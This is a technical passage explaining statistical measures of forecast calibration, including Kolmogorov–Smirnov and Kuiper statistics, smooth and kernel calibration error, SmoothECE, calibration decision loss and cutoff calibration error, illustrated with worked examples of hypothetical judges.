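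The cumulative statistics are best at detecting errors that have the same sign over a long stretch of the scale. With 350 labels and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2, the earlier judge that is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere is an example. By the normal approximation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect its error at least 97 percent of the time, against about 85 percent for binned ECE with ten bins. If the judge were instead 0.1 too low on the lower half of its cases and 0.1 too high on the upper half, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the error only about half the time.

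Errors that change sign often are even harder to detect in a plot of cumulative error, because they cancel in the running total much as they do inside a bin. Chatterjee and Barber's judge, whose probabilities alternate 100 times between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, has a true Kuiper statistic of about 0.002. With 10,000 cases spread evenly over the scale, chance alone would produce a statistic of about 0.0065. RankECE would detect these errors easily.

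The cumulative statistics use no bins, but they can jump in the same way as the population ECE. Judge D's graph falls to −0.245 over the cases at 0.49 and returns to 0 over those at 0.51, so both statistics are 0.245, whereas both would be 0 for a judge that gave 0.5 every time.

### Location and direction

The night snake and the wild boar both have large statistics, but their graphs go in opposite directions. The classifier was overconfident about night snakes and underconfident about wild boar, so lowering its confidence for all classes would help with night snakes and hurt with wild boar. For the sidewinder, it was overconfident over one range of probabilities and underconfident over another. The graph therefore goes well above and well below 0, which is why the Kuiper statistic is so much larger than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov. An ECE shows none of these differences because it discards the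 signs of the errors.

A reliability diagram is easier to read than a cumulative plot, because the error is the vertical distance to the diagonal. In a cumulative plot, the reader has to judge slopes. But a cumulative plot gives every case the same width, so it needs no histogram. The 40 scattered verdicts that dominated the first example would take up 4 percent of the width and could move the graph by at most 0.008. In the plot for all 1.28 million photographs, the level stretch at the right-hand end shows that the classifier was well calibrated for the third of them with a confidence of at least 0.97. A reliability diagram would squeeze that third into the last 3 percent of the axis.

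Neither plot can reveal errors that cancel among cases with the same stated probability. The earlier grader that gave 0.8 to both algebra and geometry answers would have a point on the diagonal and a level cumulative graph. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that addresses this. It splits the cases in each bin into two groups by their features, choosing the split that makes the difference in accuracy as large as possible, and plots both groups. This requires more information about each case than its probability and outcome, and because the method searches for differences, it will find some by chance. If the auditor can name the groups in advance, a separate cumulative plot for each avoids that search. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) combines the Kuiper statistics of many such groups into one measure.

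## Smooth and kernel calibration error

Judge D gives 0.49 to events that never happen and 0.51 to events that always do. Its ECE is 0.49 and its Kuiper statistic is 0.245, yet both would fall to 0 if it changed every probability by 0.01, to 0.50. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance from a judge to the nearest perfectly calibrated one, and ask which scores can estimate that distance from a sample.

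### Distance to calibration

The distance between two judges is the average absolute difference between the probabilities they give to the same cases. A judge's distance to calibration is its distance from the closest perfectly calibrated judge:

distance to calibration = smallest value of E|*p* − *q*| over all calibrated judges *q*

Judge D's distance is 0.01, because giving every verdict 0.50 would calibrate it. Judge A's is 0.05. No smaller change would calibrate it, because its average confidence is 0.75 and a calibrated judge's average must equal the base rate of 0.70. Judge C gives 0.52 to verdicts that are always wrong and 0.58 to verdicts that are always right. Its ECE is 0.465, but changing each confidence by only 0.03, to 0.55, would calibrate it.

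The distance to calibration has no jumps. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out, changing a judge's probabilities by ε on average changes the distance by at most ε. ECE is never smaller than the distance, because replacing each stated probability with how often the outcome occurs when the judge states it makes the judge calibrated, and ECE is the size of that change. A judge with a low ECE must therefore be close to calibration, but a judge with a high ECE may be close too.

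By this distance, Judge D counts as nearly calibrated. ECE or the Brier score is a better choice for an auditor who thinks that giving 0.51 to an event that is certain to happen is a serious error.

The distance is also hard to compute. A calibrated judge must divide the cases into groups and give each group its average outcome, and there are 115,975 ways to group just ten cases. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that finding the exact distance is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every instance. An efficient method exists when all cases are equally common and each has a settled outcome. Estimating the distance from a sample is harder still, because the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible cases, which is practically unlimited for a grader of free-text answers.

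### What probabilities and outcomes cannot reveal

Most auditors have only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with no way of telling which cases are alike. Błasiok and colleagues show with an example that this is too little to determine the distance. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to half of its cases, of which 60 percent turn out to be a yes, and 0.6 to the other half, of which 40 percent do. At least two situations fit these figures:

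- **A few large mistakes.** Most cases are coin tosses. But a tenth of all cases are certain to be a no and the judge gives them 0.6, while another tenth are certain to be a yes and it gives them 0.4. Swapping the probabilities of these two groups makes the judge calibrated. That changes a fifth of the probabilities by 0.2, so the distance is 0.04.
- **The same mistake everywhere.** Every case at 0.4 really has a 60 percent chance, and every case at 0.6 has a 40 percent chance. The nearest calibrated judge says 0.5 every time, so the distance is 0.1.

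A score computed only from probabilities and outcomes must be the same in both situations. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.5 − *α* and 0.5 + *α*, and the frequencies are again swapped, the two distances are 4*α*² and *α*. They differ by a factor of 25 when *α* = 0.01, and the factor grows without limit as *α* shrinks. So no such score can stay within a fixed multiple of the true distance.

Błasiok and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement. They call a measure consistent if it lies between two powers of the distance *d*:

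*b* × *d*ˢ ≤ measure ≤ *a* × *d*ᶜ

for some positive constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *s*. The measure is then small exactly when the judge is close to calibration. (This has nothing to do with consistency in statistics, where an estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows.) The example implies that *s* must be at least twice *c*, so the best possible approximation is quadratic. A measure could, for instance, lie between *d*² and *d*, or between *d* and √*d*.

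ECE is not consistent, because Judge D can be very close to calibrated and still have an ECE of almost 1/2. Binned ECE and the Brier score aren't consistent either. Binned ECE can be 0 for a judge that is far from calibrated, and the Brier score can be well above 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge.

An auditor can replace the true distance with the smallest and largest distances that fit the data, called the lower and upper distance. The upper distance requires the same change for all cases with the same stated probability, and is 0.03 for Judge C. The lower distance also allows changes to individual cases. Lowering 260 of Judge C's correct verdicts from 0.58 to 0.52 and raising 210 of its wrong ones from 0.52 to 0.58 would leave 500 verdicts at each value, with exactly 52 percent correct at 0.52 and 58 percent correct at 0.58. The average change would be 0.028.

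The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the upper distance is also hard to estimate. Doing better than a quadratic approximation requires a sample that grows with the number of different probabilities the judge uses. The lower distance does not have this problem, and smooth calibration error approximates it well.

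### Smooth calibration error

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced smooth calibration error in 2008, under the name of weak calibration. It is

smooth calibration error = largest value of E[ *w*(*p*) × (*Y* − *p*) ]

over all weight functions *w* that take values between −1 and 1 and are 1-Lipschitz. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than its input does, that is, |*w*(*a*) − *w*(*b*)| ≤ |*a* − *b*|. The weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can therefore differ by at most 0.02.

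Without the Lipschitz condition, the best weight would be +1 wherever the judge's probabilities are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Every error would then count in full, and the result would be ECE. The condition stops the weight from changing sign abruptly, so opposite errors at nearby probabilities largely cancel.

In the two-point example, the judge says 1/2 − ε when the outcome is 0 and 1/2 + ε when it is 1. The error *Y* − *p* is −(1/2 − ε) in the first case and 1/2 − ε in the second, and each case makes up half of the total. The expression to maximise is therefore

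½ × (1/2 − ε) × [ *w*(1/2 + ε) − *w*(1/2 − ε) ]

The difference in brackets can be at most 2ε, so the smooth calibration error is ε(1/2 − ε), or about ε/2. For Judge D, where ε = 0.01, it is 0.0049. The ECE is 0.49, a hundred times as large.

On the cumulative plot, Judge D's running total drops to −0.245 but stays there only between the probabilities 0.49 and 0.51. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the depth of this dip, 0.245, while the smooth error is its depth times its width, 0.245 × 0.02 = 0.0049.

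For a sample, the auditor gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, with neighbouring weights differing by no more than the stated probabilities do, and maximises the average of weight times error. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. For the eight forecasts from the discussion of reliability diagrams, one optimal set of weights is:

| Stated probability | Outcome | *Y* − *p* | Weight | Product |
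|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

The products add up to 0.56, so the smooth calibration error is 0.56/8 = 0.07. All the weights are close to −1 because the forecasts are too high by 0.05 on average. The small variations among the weights add the other 0.02.

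Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the lower distance. The upper bound has a short proof. For a calibrated judge *q*, the average of *w*(*q*)(*Y* − *q*) is 0 for any weight function *w*. Replacing *q* by *p* changes the weight and the error by at most |*p* − *q*| each, and neither is ever larger than 1 in absolute value, so the average changes by at most 2E|*p* − *q*|. The lower bound follows from linear programming duality.

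The guarantee for the true distance is much weaker. If the smooth error is 0.01, the lower distance is at most 0.02, and the true distance could in principle be as high as 4√0.02, or 0.57. The example of the judge with reversed frequencies shows that a true distance of 0.07 is possible. A low smooth error alone also does not limit the losses of people who act on the probabilities.

The smooth error also bounds how much a judge's Brier score falls if the judge adds the best 1-Lipschitz correction to its probabilities. The drop is at least the square of the smooth error and at most twice the smooth error, according to a result cited in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025). Judges A and D are at opposite ends of this range. Judge A has a smooth error of 0.05, and subtracting 0.05 from all its probabilities lowers its Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025.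 The correction can move Judge D's probabilities only to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers its score by 0.0097, just under twice its smooth error.

### Kernel calibration error

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two probabilities are. The kernel calibration error multiplies the errors of every pair of cases, weights each product by the similarity of their stated probabilities, and takes the square root of the average:

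kernel calibration error² = (1/*N*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*Y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) K(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)

Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed kernel calibration error in 2018 as a penalty for training neural networks. Their experiments used the Laplace kernel, K(*u*, *v*) = exp(−|*u* − *v*|), which is 1 when the two probabilities are identical and falls to 0.37 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

If three verdicts are at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and only the second is right, their errors are −0.6, 0.2 and −0.9.

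| Pair | Product of errors | Kernel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.819 | −0.098 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.741 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | −0.18 | 0.905 | −0.163 |

These contributions add up to 0.139, and each counts twice because the double sum includes every pair in both orders. Each case also pairs with itself, which adds 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.21. The total is 1.488. Dividing by 9 gives 0.165, and the square root is 0.41.

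Most of that total comes from cases paired with themselves, which bias the estimate of the squared error upwards. Leaving out these pairs and dividing by *N*(*N* − 1) instead of *N*² gives an unbiased estimate, though it can be negative.

The averaged two-bin error (ATB) is closely related to the squared Laplace error. Two cases fall on the same side of a random cut-off with probability 1 − |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ|, so ATB equals the same double sum with 1 − |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ| as the kernel. For nearby probabilities, this kernel nearly equals the Laplace kernel. The argument that ATB is truthful also applies to the squared Laplace error.

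Błasiok and colleagues prove that the kernel calibration error with the Laplace kernel is consistent. It is at least a third of the smooth calibration error and at most a constant times the square root of the lower distance. The lower bound holds because the functions that the Laplace kernel in effect uses as weights include every 1-Lipschitz weight function divided by 3.

With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(*u* − *v*)²), the measure is no longer consistent, because this kernel is almost flat near its peak. For two probabilities 0.02 apart, the Laplace kernel is 0.98 and the Gaussian is 0.9996, so opposite errors at those probabilities cancel almost completely under the Gaussian. If the errors alternate in a suitable pattern across the scale, the Gaussian error can be exponentially small while the smooth error is not, so an auditor who used the Gaussian kernel could miss real miscalibration.

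### A correction for bins

Błasiok and colleagues also suggest how to repair binned ECE. For any set of bins,

upper distance ≤ binned ECE + average bin width

where the average gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases. To see why, replace every stated probability with the share of yes outcomes in its bin, which makes the judge calibrated. No probability moves by more than its bin's gap plus the bin's width. The interval calibration error is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all possible sets of bins. It is consistent, and it is at most four times the square root of the lower distance.

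Searching all possible bins is impractical. Auditors who must use binned ECE are advised to shift all the bin edges by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result. Averaging over many such shifts removes the dependence on any one set of edges.

For example, Judge D's binned ECE with fixed edges is 0.49 for ten bins and 0 for 15. If the edges of bins 0.1 wide shift at random, an edge falls between Judge D's two values, 0.49 and 0.51, a fifth of the time, so the average ECE is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098. Adding the bin width gives 0.198. The same calculation for bins 1/15 wide gives 0.214. The two results are now close, and both are valid upper limits, but they are about 20 times the true distance of 0.01. A single bin just wide enough to hold both values would give a limit of 0.02.

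The correction is therefore most useful for certifying that a judge is close to calibration, and only when the bins are narrow. With ten bins, it adds 0.1 to every score, which is more than many published calibration errors.

### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, argue that binned ECE remains popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram, as the average distance from the diagonal. Their SmoothECE is a consistent measure with a diagram to match. The steps are:

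1. Compute the error *Y* − *p* for every case.
2. Choose a bandwidth σ. At each point *t* on the scale from 0 to 1, add up the errors, weighting each by the height at *t* of a bell curve with standard deviation σ centred on the case's *p*. Divide by the number of cases. Any part of a bell curve that would extend below 0 or above 1 folds back into the scale.
3. Take the absolute value at every *t* and integrate over the scale.
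4. Repeat with other bandwidths until the result equals σ itself. That value is the SmoothECE.

In symbols, the third step gives

*S*(σ) = ∫ | (1/*N*) Σᵢ K_σ(*t*, *p*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) | d*t*

A larger bandwidth lets more errors cancel, so *S*(σ) never rises as σ grows. It equals σ at exactly one point, and that value is the SmoothECE. For Judge D, *S* is 0.19 at a bandwidth of 0.02, 0.078 at 0.05 and 0.039 at 0.10, and its SmoothECE is 0.062. Judge A's errors are all negative, so they never cancel. Its *S* is 0.05 at every bandwidth, and so is its SmoothECE.

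The SmoothECE score is at least half the lower distance and at most twice the square root of that distance. SmoothECE uses a Gaussian kernel, which failed in the kernel calibration error. But SmoothECE's bandwidth shrinks with the score, so the smoothing cannot erase a pattern of errors that is large relative to the bandwidth.

Like binning, SmoothECE pools errors from neighbouring probabilities before taking absolute values. Its bandwidth acts much like a bin width, with the same trade-off between cancellation and noise. However, SmoothECE has no bin edges, and the auditor does not choose the bandwidth.

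To draw the diagram, Błasiok and Nakkiran keep the same bandwidth but smooth the outcomes instead of the errors. Smoothing the errors and adding them to *t* could put the curve below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a frequency. The curve's height at *t* is the weighted average outcome of cases with probabilities near *t*. Its thickness shows how many cases lie there, and a shaded band from resampling shows the uncertainty.

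The score smooths the errors rather than the outcomes because smoothing the outcomes can make a calibrated judge look miscalibrated. Suppose a judge always says 0.5 for a fair coin. The smoothed outcomes are 0.5 everywhere, but a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ spreads the predictions around 0.5. The average distance between the flat curve and the diagonal is then about 0.8σ.

So the diagram and the score can disagree by up to 0.8σ. For Judge D, the average gap in the diagram is about 0.013, a fifth of its SmoothECE. Its curve runs close to the diagonal, and a reader would be unlikely to suspect that the outcomes below and above 0.5 were completely different. The diagram also shows less detail for badly miscalibrated judges, since a SmoothECE of 0.2 means averaging over a large part of the scale.

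*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the diagram for not showing sharpness, roughly how informative the probabilities are. The omission made it harder to compare two recalibration methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression. The plots used only 5,000 test cases because of memory limits.

For a judge that uses only a few values, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend giving each value its own bin. One of their examples is a set of 2003 rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, all in multiples of 10 percent. For other judges, their software package, relplot, computes SmoothECE, binned ECE and the Laplace-kernel error. It can also draw binned diagrams, but its PyPI page describes this as "Not recommended for usage".

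An auditor should also check which measure a paper means. Lane warns that another metric, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, is also called Smooth ECE. Neither metric is the same as the smooth calibration error.

### Consistent measures can disagree

The table gives population values for the four judges. The last column is a version of ATB by Hartline and colleagues that uses absolute values instead of squares and divides by the number of cases instead of its square. It is not truthful, but it is always between one third and three times the lower distance.

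| Judge | ECE | Upper distance | Smooth error | Laplace-kernel error | SmoothECE | Absolute two-bin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.465 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.031 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.010 |

Judge B is calibrated by every measure, and Judge A's error is about 0.05 on all of them. But Judge A has the highest smooth error of the four, while its kernel error and SmoothECE are lower than those of C and D. The rankings differ, even though all three measures are consistent, because the kernel error and SmoothECE are roughly proportional to the square root of the distance for judges like C and D. If ε in the two-point example shrinks by a factor of 100, the smooth error shrinks by about the same factor, but the kernel error and SmoothECE shrink only by a factor of 10.

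Consistency ensures that a measure approaches 0 as a judge's distance from calibration does, but it does not determine how the measure ranks judges that are some way from calibration. An auditor who wants a score close to that distance should use the smooth error or the absolute two-bin error.

Błasiok and colleagues compared several measures on simulated forecasts. They started with a calibrated judge whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then used temperature scaling to push them towards either the ends or 0.5. With 10,000 cases, all the measures behaved similarly when the probabilities were pushed towards the ends, which made the judge overconfident. When they were pushed towards 0.5, binned ECE and interval calibration error became much higher than the smooth and kernel errors.

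In the extreme, when every probability is almost exactly 0.5, the distance to calibration and the three consistent measures approach 0, but binned ECE approaches 0.25. With 20 equal-width bins, an edge lies at 0.5, so probabilities just below and just above it fall into different bins. A quarter of the events in the lower bin happen and three quarters of those in the upper bin do, so each bin's gap is about 0.25.

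### Labels and computing time

The next table compares the measures for a sample of *N* cases, where *d* is the lower distance. The third column gives the number of labels needed to estimate each measure to within ε, ignoring constant factors.

| Measure | Range | Labels | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth error | *d*/2 to 2*d* | 1/ε² | *N* log² *N* |
| Absolute two-bin error | *d*/3 to 3*d* | 1/ε² | *N* log *N* |
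| Laplace-kernel error | *d*/6 to a multiple of √*d* | 1/ε² | *N*² by the formula |
| Interval error, with random shifts | *d* to 6√*d* | 1/ε³ | about *N* per shift |
| SmoothECE | *d*/2 to 2√*d* | 1/(σε²) | slightly more than *N* |

The absolute two-bin error is the simplest way to approximate the lower distance because, like ATB, it requires sorting the cases only once. The best earlier method for computing the lower distance itself takes time proportional to *N*² log *N*, even for an answer accurate only to within 1/√*N*.

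For the Laplace-kernel error, Błasiok and colleagues suggest averaging a random selection of 10*N* pairs instead of all *N*². If the auditor sorts the cases by probability, the exact double sum takes a single pass, so random selection is unnecessary. The auditor keeps a running total of the errors so far and multiplies it by exp(−gap) at each step up the list, where the gap is the difference between neighbouring probabilities. Multiplying each case's error by the running total gives its contribution from all earlier cases. With a few thousand labels, any of these methods is fast enough, and sampling noise matters more than speed.

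None of the measures is free of that noise. For a perfectly calibrated judge with probabilities spread evenly over the scale, normal approximations give roughly these scores:

| Labels | Binned ECE, 10 bins | SmoothECE | Smooth error | Laplace-kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.005 | 0.004 |

The noise in the smooth and kernel calibration errors shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The noise in SmoothECE shrinks more slowly, with the cube root, because a lower score also means a smaller bandwidth and less averaging. With 350 labels, a SmoothECE of 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration, so an auditor still has to compare the score with scores from a simulated calibrated judge.

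These figures assume that the judge did not learn from the cases in the audit. For a judge that did, Futami and Nitanda prove a limit on the difference between the smooth error on the training cases and in the population. The limit grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of cases. For gradient-boosted trees, a common method that adds up many small decision trees, their theory guarantees a smooth error of ε after about 1/ε rounds of training on roughly 1/ε² cases. The guarantee requires each tree to be at least as deep as the number of input features, but Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the trees people use are often much shallower.

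Hartline and colleagues prove that, with *N* labels, ATB can tell a calibrated judge from one with a smooth error of at least *C*/√*N*, where *C* is a constant, and that no test can do better by more than a constant factor. The theorem does not specify the value of *C*. If *C* were 2, for example, 350 labels would be enough to detect a smooth error of 0.11, and detecting one of 0.02 would take 10,000.

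## Calibration measures tied to the cost of bad decisions

By the smooth measures, Judge D is nearly calibrated, because moving its probabilities by 0.01 would calibrate it. Suppose a far more harmful judge, Judge E, gives a 51 percent chance of rain on every dry day and a 49 percent chance on every rainy day, with equally many of each. Saying 50 percent every day would calibrate it, so its distance to calibration is also at most 0.01. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent would always make the wrong choice with Judge E, carrying it on every dry day and getting wet on every rainy one, and would always make the right choice with Judge D.

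The umbrella carrier would still always be wrong if the probabilities were 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, for any tiny ε. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give this example with 50.01 and 49.99 percent in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. They point out that a smooth measure changes gradually with the probabilities, but people's actions change abruptly at a threshold. ECE also gives the two judges similar scores, 0.49 for D and 0.51 for E.

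### Swap regret and Calibration Decision Loss

A more direct approach is to measure what people lose by trusting the judge. Suppose a user picks the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. Swap regret is how much more the user could have earned, on average, by reading each stated probability as some other number, chosen in hindsight. Write *U*(*a*, *Y*) for the payoff of action *a* when the outcome is *Y*, and *a*(*p*) for the best action at probability *p*. Then

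swap regret = largest value of E[ *U*(*a*(σ(*p*)), *Y*) − *U*(*a*(*p*), *Y*) ]

over all maps σ from probabilities to probabilities. The best map replaces each stated probability with the true frequency behind it, so swap regret is also what the user would gain from perfect recalibration. If the umbrella carrier earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, swap regret is 1 with Judge E and 0 with Judge D.

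(Some papers let the replacement depend only on the action taken. That can give a lower figure for a single user, but the maximum over all users is the same.)

A badly calibrated judge can also cause a user no regret. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who says 0.4 on half of the days and 0.6 on the other half, when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but recalibration would not change anyone's decision about an umbrella. It would matter to a user who can bet on rain, bet against it, or take a certain payoff of 0.6, if a winning bet pays 1. At a forecast of 0.4 or 0.6, neither bet looks better than the certain payoff, so the user takes the payoff. The right bet would have paid 0.8 on average, so the swap regret is 0.2.

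Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the largest swap regret over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. If a user's payoffs span a wider range, the maximum regret grows in proportion. Each such task corresponds to a proper scoring rule, and the user's swap regret is that score's miscalibration term. For example, the Brier score's miscalibration term is the swap regret of a user who receives a payoff of 1 − (*p* − *Y*)² by acting on *p*.

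| Judge | Distance to calibration (upper) | ECE | Regret at a threshold of 1/2 | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 and 0.55, both 0.05 too high) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |
| B (always 0.70, calibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (0.52 always wrong, 0.58 always right) | 0.03 | 0.465 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (0.49 never happens, 0.51 always happens) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| E (0.51 never happens, 0.49 always happens) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |

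Judge D's CDL is high because of users who can decline to bet. CDL is the worst case over all possible users, so it can greatly overstate a particular user's loss.

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

A low ECE therefore protects every user. Judge E nearly reaches the upper limit, which shows that the bound needs the factor of 2, but Hartline, Wu and Yang state the bound without it.

How far CDL falls below the upper limit depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a judge's probabilities run evenly from 0.1 to 1 and are all 0.1 too high. A user with a threshold of 1/2 makes wrong choices only when the judge gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and each wrong choice loses little because the true frequency is close to 1/2. The ECE is 0.1 but the CDL is only 0.011. If the judge instead gives 0.55 every time and the true frequency is 0.45, the ECE is again 0.1 but the CDL is 0.18.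 For forecasts made in sequence, Hu and Wu found a method whose expected CDL shrinks almost as fast as 1 over the square root of the number of forecasts, a rate that no method can guarantee for ECE.

### Testable and actionable

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) names two requirements for a calibration measure. It should be testable, meaning an auditor can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. It should also be actionable, meaning a low value limits the losses of people who act on the probabilities.

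ECE and CDL are actionable but not testable. Rossellini and colleagues prove a strong version of this for ECE. Suppose a recalibration method uses *n* cases and guarantees a low ECE whatever the relation between cases and outcomes. Unless the outcomes are nearly certain, the recalibrated judge must then usually give almost all cases one of at most *n*² distinct probabilities. Platt scaling, for example, produces a continuous curve, so it cannot offer this guarantee. The smooth calibration error is testable but, as Judge E shows, not actionable.

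The conflict largely disappears for judges that use a few well-separated values. Rossellini and colleagues show that if a judge's values are at least *b* apart, its ECE is at most (1 + 1/*b*) times its distance to calibration. For a grader that answers in multiples of 0.1, the factor is 11. Judge E's values are 0.02 apart, so its factor is 51, and its ECE exactly equals this upper bound.

For judges in general, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can satisfy both requirements if users act on the exact probabilities. The argument is short:

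1. Take a calibrated judge whose probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In the long run, nobody who trusts it has any regret.
2. Draw a sample of any size. No two cases share a probability, so within the sample the observed frequency at every stated probability is 0 or 1.
3. Consider the user who earns 1 − (*a* − *Y*)² for choosing the number *a*. This user simply chooses *a* = *p*. In hindsight, the user could have replaced each *p* with the outcome and earned 1 every time. The regret in the sample is the average of (*p* − *Y*)², which is always at least 1/9.
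4. An actionable measure must be at least as large as the regret in any set of cases, including this sample. It is therefore at least 1/9 on every sample.
5. A testable measure must approach 0 on large samples from a calibrated judge, which contradicts step 4.

The proof assumes that the auditor computes the measure directly on the sample, but a cleverer estimator wouldn't help. In the earlier coin-toss example, an auditor cannot tell the two situations apart, even though swap regret is 0 in one and large in the other.

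The contradiction depends on reinterpreting every stated probability separately. A user choosing between two actions may only want to know whether each action was right on average. The auditor can group the cases by action and compare the frequency in each group with the user's threshold. Two averages are easy to estimate, so an auditor who knows the threshold has little need for a measure that covers every user.

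### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues escape the contradiction by limiting which mistakes count. Their cutoff calibration error is

cutoff calibration error = largest value of | E[ (*Y* − *p*) × 1(*p* is in *I*) ] |

over all intervals *I* between 0 and 1, where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On a sample, this is the Kuiper statistic from the plot of cumulative error, as long as tied cases stay together.

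Suppose a user acts whenever the judge's probability *p* is at least τ, where the loss is τ for acting by mistake and 1 − τ for failing to act by mistake. The user's average loss exceeds that of the best monotone rule, meaning one that switches only once between acting and not acting as *p* rises, by at most twice the cutoff error. If a higher threshold τ′ would have worked better, the two rules differ only for cases with *p* between τ and τ′, where the user acted and should not have. The extra loss is the average of τ − *Y* over those cases, multiplied by their share of all cases. Since *p* is at least τ there, the extra loss is at most the same quantity with *p* in place of τ, which the cutoff error limits for any interval. The same argument covers a lower threshold. A rule that acts only on low probabilities involves two intervals, so the limit doubles.

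Judge E has a cutoff error of 0.255. At a threshold of 1/2, the guarantee therefore limits the extra cost to 0.51, and the actual extra cost is 0.5.

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, whatever the judge. With *n* labels, the estimate is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √*n*

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The rate is good but the constant is very large. At 95 percent confidence, the formula allows an error of 1.2 with 350 labels, which guarantees nothing, and takes about 200,000 labels to reach 0.05. Actual noise is much smaller. By the Brownian-motion approximation, a calibrated judge with *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2 would average about 0.04 on 350 labels.

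Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression brings the cutoff error towards 0 at the same square-root rate, much faster than the sixth-root bound for ECE. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because its output can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

However, the cutoff error ignores gains from decision rules that switch back and forth as the probability rises. Rossellini and colleagues argue that such rules are unrealistic, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this assumes something about the judge's errors that is hard to check. For the earlier judge, whose probabilities alternate 100 times between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, the cutoff error is about 0.002, but a user with a threshold of 1/2 who knew the pattern could gain about 0.04 more per decision. Bairaktari and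 colleagues also complain that the cutoff error overlooks systematic overconfidence. That is too strong, because correcting overconfidence usually means pulling probabilities towards the middle without changing their order, which a monotone rule allows.

An auditor could try to cover every kind of mistake by raising the cutoff error to a power below 1, which makes small values larger. Bairaktari and colleagues show that this can work only if the power is 2/3 or less. ChatGPT Pro found both the exponent and the proof. Even with a power of 2/3, the estimation error shrinks more slowly, as 1 over the cube root of the number of labels instead of 1 over the square root.

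### Soft-binned decision loss

The other workaround still covers every kind of mistake but changes how people use the probabilities. If users round probabilities before acting, for example from 0.7134 to 0.7, many cases share each rounded value, and an auditor can estimate how often the event occurs in those cases.

Several older measures become actionable if users adjust the probabilities before acting on them. Binned ECE limits the regret of users who round to the same bins, and SmoothECE limits the regret of users who add random noise. In both cases, the sampling error falls only as one over the cube root of the number of labels. Hartline, Wu and Yang proved that adding suitable noise to a judge at distance ε from calibration reduces its ECE and CDL to the order of √ε, and that no method of adjusting each probability separately can do better in general. An auditor can therefore use the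 square root of the smooth calibration error as a guarantee for users who add such noise, but its sampling error falls only as one over the fourth root of the number of labels.

Bairaktari and colleagues get close to the square-root rate with the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). The steps are:

1. Choose a number *m* and round each stated probability at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/*m*, so that the average stays at *p*. With *m* = 8, for example, 0.77 becomes 0.875 with probability 0.16 and 0.75 otherwise.
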